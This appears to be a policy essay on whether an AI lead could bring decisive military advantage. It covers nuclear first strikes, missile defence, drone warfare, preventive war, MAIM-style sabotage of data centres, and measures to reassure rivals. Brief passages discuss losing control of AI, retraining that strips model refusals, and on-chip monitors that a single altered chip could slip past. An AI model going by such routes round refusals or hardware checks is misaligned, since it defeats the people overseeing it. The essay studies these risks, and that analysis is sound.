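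Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. The search covers tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine faint clues from sonar, magnetic sensors, underwater drones and satellite images of wakes. But the attacker would need to locate every submarine at once, because a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. The defender could also jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Winter-Levy cites an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least twenty years.

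The Cold War offers some support for the other side. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The Navy still never came close to being able to destroy them all in one strike.

Russia and China also keep missiles on trucks that move between hiding places. AI looks better suited to finding these trucks, because American satellites and intercepts probably already supply more data than analysts can read. China also parades the trucks through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures for training a model. Winter-Levy thinks AI could shrink by orders of magnitude the area that an attacker has to search and bomb. But the defender doesn't need good AI to hang netting over roads, build decoy trucks, drive faster, or move at night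 or under cloud.

A missile defence system would have less than 30 minutes to track perhaps hundreds of missiles moving at 20 times the speed of sound, tell the warheads from decoys, and destroy the warheads. Winter-Levy says the United States might spend $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that could perhaps stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Even a perfect system would leave other ways to deliver a bomb, such as the nuclear-powered torpedo Russia is developing, which can supposedly travel thousands of miles.

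Winter-Levy considers a cyberattack on the networks that carry launch orders the most plausible way for AI to help an attacker, and also the hardest to assess. It might delay retaliation long enough for the attacker to hunt down the submarines and trucks that carry missiles. But nuclear powers build many backups into these networks and bury some command bunkers 700 metres underground. They also prepare to retaliate if no order gets through. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, and the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to launch its missiles if its leaders were dead. The attacker also can't rehearse on the real networks, because the target might mistake the rehearsal for the start of a war.

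### Why 95 per cent is not enough

The podcast's written summary, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (2026), considers a first strike that is 95 per cent effective. Against 300 warheads, it would leave 15. The table shows the results at other rates, assuming each warhead has the same independent chance of surviving. The last column adds a missile defence that stops nine out of ten surviving warheads, far better than any existing system.

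| Share of warheads destroyed | Average number left of 300 | Chance that none are left | Chance that none get through the defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | Practically zero | 5% |
| 95% | 15 | 1 in 5 million | 22% |
| 99% | 3 | 5% | 74% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% | 97% |

Even if the first strike destroyed 95 per cent of the warheads, an attacker with this hypothetical shield would have almost a four-in-five chance of losing at least one city. To have a 95 per cent chance of destroying every warhead in the first strike, it would have to miss no more than about one in 6,000.

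Real failures would cluster, because a missed submarine keeps all its warheads. For the same average rate of destruction, clustering makes complete success more likely but failure much worse. At the extreme, the attacker would have a 95 per cent chance of destroying everything and a 5 per cent chance of facing all 300 warheads.

The number of surviving warheads needed to deter an attack is a political judgement. Many academics think even a tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would be so devastating that the rest hardly matters. But American governments have long held that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, a view known as *damage limitation*. Luisa Rodriguez, who conducted the interview, found this fairly persuasive and suggested that a country able to destroy 295 of 300 missiles might decide differently from one facing all 300.

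A strike that is 95 per cent effective fails to disarm the enemy, but the ability to carry one out might still make the leader's threats more credible. Winter-Levy expects that advantage to be limited, because the outcome of disputes between nuclear powers depends largely on which side cares more and will run greater risks. The United States and South Korea have a combined economy about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, but they still can't make it give way on matters it considers vital.

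### Whether far better AI would remove these limits

The case for deterrence depends on the defender having time to respond. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress turns into a usable advantage with how fast threatened states adapt. He and Lalwani accept that a takeoff lasting weeks or months could change their conclusion.

A breakthrough in analysing intelligence would be the hardest to notice. If AI suddenly got much better at finding missile trucks in satellite images, outsiders might not know. Chyba similarly wrote in 2020 that rivals can watch tests of a missile defence system, but without spies they may learn nothing about a government's advances in AI or cyber weapons until it uses them. A breakthrough in analysing intelligence also comes closest to Yudkowsky's discontinuous advantage, because the leader could gain it without building anything new. The United States already collects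 the satellite images and has the missiles to attack the trucks.

Winter-Levy replies that governments would still need to test the system, rewrite their plans and rehearse thousands of steps without alarming the target. Lalwani doubts that an American president would trust an AI system that claimed to have located all of China's nuclear weapons, when the only full test would be a nuclear war. These are good reasons to expect delay, but a leader who feared losing the advantage within months might accept less evidence.

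Pimpale goes further, arguing that the obstacles to a disarming strike are cost rather than physics. Radar satellites could spot the wakes of moving submarines, satellites with lasers could detect stationary ones down to about 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones could then follow them. The same radar satellites could track missile trucks. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would shoot down any missiles that survived. More accurate weapons could use much smaller warheads, which he estimates would reduce deaths from millions to tens of thousands and make leaders less reluctant to strike.

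His argument depends on the *cost-exchange ratio*, the amount one side must spend to cancel out each dollar the other spends. The defence loses this exchange if a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, but wins it if AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the rival's missiles still cost $1 million.

The calculation leaves out the interceptors' positions. Interceptors in low orbit circle the Earth, so most are out of reach when a missile takes off. If one in fifty is close enough, the leader has to buy fifty interceptors, at a cost of $5 million, for every missile that takes off in the same area at once, and the rival's missiles are again cheaper. Pimpale also expects the savings by the mid-2030s and imagines several huge construction projects. His scenario therefore supports the value of a lead that lasts for years, but provides little evidence about a lead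 of six months.

A system far beyond human ability might instead find a method nobody has thought of, and today's obstacles can't rule that out. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues that some of the problems may be too hard to compute even for extremely advanced AI, but Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale expects early superintelligence to reach technologies people already foresee before unknown ones. He points out that H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a novel in 1914, about thirty years before anyone built one. One correct prediction is weak evidence, but it is reasonable to expect the first new weapons to be recognisable.

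LawAI argues in a commentary that if nuclear deterrence survives, the winner of the AI race will not rule the world. If deterrence doesn't survive, the world will be in grave danger whoever wins, because countries will take great risks to keep their ability to retaliate.

### A lead over today's AI and a lead over a close rival

The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether any country should hurry to build AGI before its rivals. They accept for the sake of argument that AGI would bring a decisive strategic advantage, but argue that racing increases the risks of losing control of AI, of someone misusing it and of an enemy starting a preventive war. Better technical safety research would mainly address the risk of losing control.

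They illustrate the choice with a game. Each side gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1 to reflect the dangers, but a side that races alone still gets 4, so each side has a reason to race.

The result changes if a side that races alone gets less than 3, rather than 4, because its better AI doesn't let it dominate anyone. A side then does best by holding back as long as its rival also holds back. The case for racing depends heavily on how much military power an AI lead brings.

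Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that an AI lead would bring a decisive military advantage. They imagine AI advancing through a series of capability levels. Very advanced AI might easily defeat a country using today's systems but give no decisive advantage over a country one level behind. To have a decisive advantage, the leader might need to be at level 30 while its rival is at level 15. People who want to race often assume instead that, at some level, AI can defeat anyone who has weaker AI.

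The number of levels between two rivals depends on the pace of progress. If each level is a doubling of capability, a rival six months behind is one and a half levels behind when capability doubles every four months, and 15 levels behind when it doubles every 12 days. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that AI that improves its own algorithms might produce large leads, and call this an open question. Their argument is therefore strong against someone who expects steady progress, but weaker against Aschenbrenner, who expects an intelligence explosion.

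They also draw on Ding and Dafoe's view that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of important weapons, such as drones. Robotics is progressing comparatively slowly, so better AI may not produce those weapons quickly.

### Drones in Ukraine

Ukraine did not need a lead in AI to mass-produce drones for its war with Russia. Ukrainian officials said the country made more than a million in 2024, most of them small and cheap. Many of the motors, batteries and other parts came from China.

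In *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, a September 2024 talk, Scharre describes visiting Ukrainian drone makers that year. People were flying most of the drones by remote control. Both sides jammed the radio links, so they lost drones at a very high rate and needed a constant supply of new ones. Ukrainian engineers were trying to get around the jamming with drones that could fly the last stretch on their own.

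Scharre watched one of them. The pilot chose a target and took his hands off the controls, and the drone flew into it. The software kept a patch of pixels in the centre of the picture, without any sophisticated machine learning. Scharre described its developer as "essentially a guy in his garage". He judged the AI on the battlefield to be several years behind the best available, even though both armies badly needed better drones.

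This is evidence against an AI lead quickly becoming military superiority, since a lag of several years is much longer than the gap between American and Chinese models. It also suggests that a rival with slightly worse AI could do well if it built more drones. Under Lanchester's square law, a side with a third as many drones needs each one to be nine times as effective to match its opponent. China makes most of the world's small civilian drones, so the United States would probably have fewer.

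The evidence is limited because Scharre spoke in 2024, and Ukraine was short of money, computers and time to develop better systems. Drones that could recognise targets, work together and ignore jamming might be many times as effective as the ones he saw. A software update could improve a million drones at once if they already carried suitable chips. Large numbers of drones and good AI therefore make each other more useful, and a leader that had already built the drones could turn a better model into military force quite quickly.

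### Comparing the routes to a decisive advantage

Pimpale proposes six questions for judging any supposed route to a decisive strategic advantage. He requires that the leader be able to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own, and that it plausibly be willing to do so. A plague that killed nearly everyone would not count for a democracy, because no democracy would use it. The answers below cover the three kinds of attack, based on the evidence available in 2026.

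| Question | Cyberattack | Disarming nuclear strike | Mass drone attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could it plausibly bring domination? | Not by itself | Only if almost nothing survived | Not against a nuclear power |
| Is the technology ready? | Yes, against weak defences | Missiles are, but finding every target is not | Yes, in simple forms |
| Who could do it? | States, companies and perhaps small groups | A very few states | States with large factories |
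| What materials does it need? | Computers | Missiles, satellites, sensors and interceptors | Motors, batteries, chips and explosives |
| How long would it take to prepare? | Days to months | Probably years | Months to years |
| What could counter it? | Repairs, backups and isolated networks | Decoys, hidden submarines and more launchers | Jamming, interceptors and the enemy's own drones |

Pimpale adds that to overcome a nuclear power's deterrent, the technology leader must also leave the enemy's leaders unable or unwilling to retaliate, put their weapons out of action, or make retaliation do too little harm to matter. Hacking that worked against ordinary companies would do none of these, and neither would drones that worked in trenches.

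Pimpale also distinguishes capabilities that a state can reveal from those it must hide. A nuclear arsenal still works as a threat when everyone knows about it, but a secret way into an enemy's command network stops working once the enemy finds and closes it. The leader can't easily use such access to make demands, because a convincing threat would reveal too much. It would have to attack without warning and hope that a weapon it had never fully tested worked the first time.

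## What rivals can do before a lead matures, 2025 to 2026

A country that falls behind in AI can act before the leader finishes its weapons, because it still has its own army, hackers and nuclear missiles. A lead therefore has to last longer than rivals need to react, as Hanson argued in 2008, and longer than they need to catch up.

Suppose the leader needs M months to turn its model into a usable force. A rival notices the danger after V months and needs another R months to prepare an attack. It can strike in time if V + R is less than M. If the leader needs 36 months, and the rival notices after 12 and prepares for 6, the rival can attack 18 months before the leader is ready, even if it would need a decade to build such a force itself. If the leader needs only 6 months, the same rival is too late. Faster conversion therefore leaves rivals less time to attack, but it also gives them a reason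 to attack early, on doubtful evidence.

### Why a promise may not be enough

A promise by the leader not to use its advantage would be hard to trust, because the leader would make it while still vulnerable and decide whether to keep it after becoming too strong to punish. Political scientists call this a *commitment problem*. Robert Powell gave the standard account in 2006, showing that a shift in power can cause a war even between states that know each other's strength and aims.

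Suppose two states, a leader and a rival, dispute something worth 10 points a year for ten years, or 100 in all. If they fight today, each has an even chance of winning everything and loses 10 points to the war either way, so each can expect 40. Both would do better with a deal that gave the rival 45 and the leader 55.

Now suppose the leader will have decisive AI weapons after the first year and would then have a 95 per cent chance of winning a war. The rival would then lose more by fighting for the remaining 90 points than it could expect to gain, so it would give in even if the leader offered it nothing. It can therefore count only on the first year's share, at most 10 points. That is less than the 40 it expects from fighting now, so it attacks, although both sides would have preferred the deal.

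Real governments are less certain than this. If the leader never gains the advantage, or gains it and keeps its word, the rival gets its 45 points. If the leader breaks its word after the first year, the rival gets only 4.5. Whether the rival should attack depends on how likely it thinks a broken promise is and how damaging a war would be.

| Cost of war to each side | What the rival expects from fighting now | The rival attacks if it puts the chance of betrayal above |
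|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 12% |
| 25 | 25 | 49% |
| 40 | 10 | 86% |
| 50 | 0 | It never attacks |

The last row is closest to the position of two nuclear powers. But the example probably overstates how willing they would be to wait, because a government that feared for its survival would have more to lose than the thing in dispute.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use similar reasoning to argue against a US race to superintelligence. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments know it. A rival would then see the American project as a threat to its existence. The United States could avoid a serious risk of war only if its rivals didn't understand the stakes, if it kept the project secret, or if its rivals thought they could still win the race. The first condition contradicts the assumption about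 what governments know, and the second is unlikely for a project of that size. The third requires a close race, which the United States might lose.

American statements have given rivals some reason to worry. Katzke and Futerman cite Amodei, who in October 2024 wanted democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and hoped for an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union collapsed that year, an event the Russian and Chinese governments view negatively.

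Katzke and Futerman suggest that a rival could also attack data centres and chip factories with hackers or conventional weapons, and hope that the fighting stayed short of all-out war. On the figures in the last row of the table, a rival that sees an even chance of betrayal would value waiting at about 25 points. A raid with an even chance of removing the danger would be worth about 35 if it brought no retaliation, so the rival would gain from the raid as long as the risk of all-out war was below 29 per cent. If the loss from all-out war were 200 points instead of 50, the limit would be about 5 per cent.

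Governments have carried out such raids, but against weaker opponents. The United States bombed Iran's nuclear programme in 2025, when Iran had no nuclear weapons. It considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not do so, and it had earlier ignored von Neumann's advice to bomb the Soviet Union.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argue that a state which tries to dominate the world through AI endangers its rivals whether it succeeds or fails. If it succeeds, it can do what it likes to them, and if it loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger. Rivals therefore have good reason to sabotage the project, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose using the threat of sabotage to deter states from starting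 one. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

Sabotage could range from secretly degrading a training run to bombing a data centre. Hendrycks and his co-authors think sabotage would be relatively easy, and that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers. To keep that position stable, they want governments to tell each other how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside.

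A weakness in comparing MAIM to nuclear deterrence is that MAIM requires a government to attack first, in peacetime, because of what it believes about a rival's software. In the Cold War, each side threatened to retaliate after a nuclear attack, which would have been hard to mistake for anything else.

Those beliefs could easily be wrong. Satellites can photograph a data centre but can't show what its chips are computing. Hendrycks and colleagues treat preparing cyberattacks on data centres as a technical problem with a clear solution, but they list watching rival projects among the "wicked" problems, which have no clear solution. More openness would help, but if a leader lets inspectors into its data centres, the data centres also become easier to spy on.

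It is also unclear how much sabotage would achieve. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that it could delay the most advanced systems but doubt that it could stop AI progress permanently. Copies of a finished model can survive elsewhere, and a rich country can rebuild. But when leads are short, a delay may be enough to erase one. If the leader is seven months ahead and loses data centres that take a year to replace, its rival could be five months ahead by the time they reopen. The leader would then have a strong reason to attack the rival's data centres in return. Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that both sides will foresee this and hold back, while Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that the attacks would escalate into war.

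The hardest problem is deciding what should trigger an attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors distinguish "subnuclear dominance", such as the ability to wreck a country's infrastructure by hacking, from a "strategic monopoly" that also defeats its nuclear deterrent. A rival has much more reason to risk war over a strategic monopoly, but the same general-purpose model might lead to either one, or be used only for ordinary work such as writing office software.

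Governments could instead draw the line where AI research starts to amplify itself, but rivals might notice that point too late. Drawing the line early enough to be safe would require attacking ordinary companies, while a later line might be crossed only after the leader was already too strong. Hendrycks and his co-authors also call this a wicked problem, and they propose that governments agree on thresholds in advance. That is sensible, but no government has publicly announced a threshold. MAIM is persuasive as a warning that rivals may attack, but less so as a system that would reliably prevent a race.

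### How likely a preventive war is

The political scientist Matthew Rendall and the philosophers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026) that the United States could lose the race, provoke a war, or lose control of AI altogether. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung had earlier co-written *Against racing to AGI*.

They think AI could cause a war even if it gave nobody a decisive advantage. Governments can count missiles and aircraft, but they have no reliable way to measure what a rival's AI can do, so both sides might expect to win. One of them might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already disabled its systems. A government that wrongly feared a disarming strike might fire first in a crisis.

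Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that a preventive attack is likely. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so leaders will probably dismiss it as science fiction. An attacker might not be able to destroy a whole AI programme. It is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over computing that looks harmless. They think this could change if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. The United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba in 1962, and a government might take the same risk to avoid permanent domination.

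Disbelief therefore makes a preventive war less likely for now, but it also leaves governments less prepared for losing control of AI. If a dramatic demonstration suddenly changed their minds, they might have to choose, with no agreement in place, between attacking and waiting.

Taiwan could make this worse, because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it as its own territory. A war there could begin for reasons unrelated to AI and still determine who leads in AI.

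Rendall and his co-authors criticise Aschenbrenner for assuming that the United States could reach superintelligence without China attacking first. They recommend cooperating on safety research and sharing the results, since no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. The United States set a precedent during the Cold War when it gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

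### How a leader could reassure its rivals

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not threaten their survival even if it could. They point out that doing so would be in America's interest, because a preventive war would be terrible even for the winner.

They identify two difficulties. In the *power shift problem*, penalties that look large today may mean little to a country that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. In the *type shift problem*, American leaders may be sincere now but change their minds or lose office before the advantage arrives.

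An expensive peaceful gesture isn't enough to show that a leader will keep its promise. In the numerical example, the leader gains about 40 points by breaking its promise after the first year. Having already given up 50 points on a show of goodwill doesn't change that gain, because those points are lost either way. An aggressive leader would therefore make the same gesture to avoid being attacked. A penalty that applies only if the leader breaks its word works better, but it has to be larger than 40 points.

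| Measure | How it might reassure rivals | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Public promises | Breaking them damages the leader's reputation | A dominant country may not need its reputation, and its voters may not mind |
| Respect for sovereignty in the written rules for AI models | Models refuse to help with conquest | Developers can't make models refuse reliably, and retraining can remove the refusals |
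| Limits built into AI chips | Rivals can check what the chips are doing | The technology may take years, and ordinary research can still produce weapons |
| More power for Congress over war and covert action | The president can't attack alone | A short attack by machines may fall outside the legal definition of a conflict |
| Chips held in another country | The host can destroy them if the leader breaks its word | The leader may be able to seize them or do without them |
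| Weapons that fire only after an enemy attack | They can't carry out a first strike | Either side may deceive their sensors, and the leader may have other weapons |
| Automatic shutdown of the leader's own systems after a first strike | Attacking becomes costly | An enemy may fake the evidence that triggers it |

The weapons that fire only in defence are a later version of Drexler's active shields. Patell and Guest consider the last three measures highly speculative and far beyond what the American government would accept today. Some of the milder measures could backfire. If the Pentagon suddenly wrote special rules for AI-designed weapons, rivals might conclude that it was about to acquire such weapons.

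Rivals would find it hard to trust limits built into chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose putting a second processor on each AI chip to report on its work and enforce agreed rules. China and the United States would each worry that the other's designers had hidden a back door in it. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could supply its own processor, with the chip locking itself if the two gave conflicting results.

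Inspectors would also test a random sample of finished chips. If they tested one in a thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 altered chips. But Aarne and Petrie note that someone might need to compromise only one chip to smuggle out a powerful model, and that chip would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being tested.

Patell and Guest accept that none of this would fully reassure a rival that was sure the United States would gain a decisive advantage and use it. They are more hopeful about rivals that are unsure. In the table where war costs each side 25, a rival that puts the chance of betrayal at 60 per cent attacks, while one that puts it at 40 per cent waits. A set of imperfect measures might be enough to move a rival from attacking to waiting. The measures would also have to work only until the rival caught up, which could be soon if leads stay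 as short as they have been. This is the best argument for trying them, although nobody knows how likely betrayal would have to seem before a real government attacked.

### What Washington and Beijing have done

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to set up regular talks on AI and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are almost identical. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese version calls them an AI dialogue. Both describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November.

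On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to use the talks to compare how they test advanced models before release and to prevent misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the two countries would keep competing.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese news agency Xinhua described Xi's words more broadly, reporting that he wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). In 2024 Xi and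 President Biden had agreed more narrowly that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

A rule about human involvement or a warning channel could make an accidental war less likely. But neither deals with the commitment problem, because a president could personally order a disarming strike that AI had made possible. The two governments have not announced any limits on how powerful their AI can become, or any way to inspect each other's projects. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that at the Shenzhen summit Trump claimed the lead in AI and said, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation". Xi had said in July that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country".

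Meanwhile, the United States is trying to extend its lead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. If the restrictions work, the United States will have more time for safety work, as Aschenbrenner wanted, but China will have more reason to fear what comes next.

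Neither the United States nor China is publicly acting as though a decisive lead were close. The United States still licenses sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a second-tier AI chip, which would be strange if it expected AI to settle the contest within a year or two. Bessent said China had ordered few because it was building its own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind. A government that expected to be overpowered soon would probably buy every chip it could get. Rendall and his co-authors also see none of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and little sign that China is racing to superintelligence.

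This evidence has limits, because a frightened government might hide its preparations, and China may avoid American chips for fear of depending on them. Chinese hackers already have some means of sabotage. Patell and Guest suggest that these hackers could already cut power to important data centres, using access like that gained in Volt Typhoon, a hacking campaign against American infrastructure that US agencies described in 2024.
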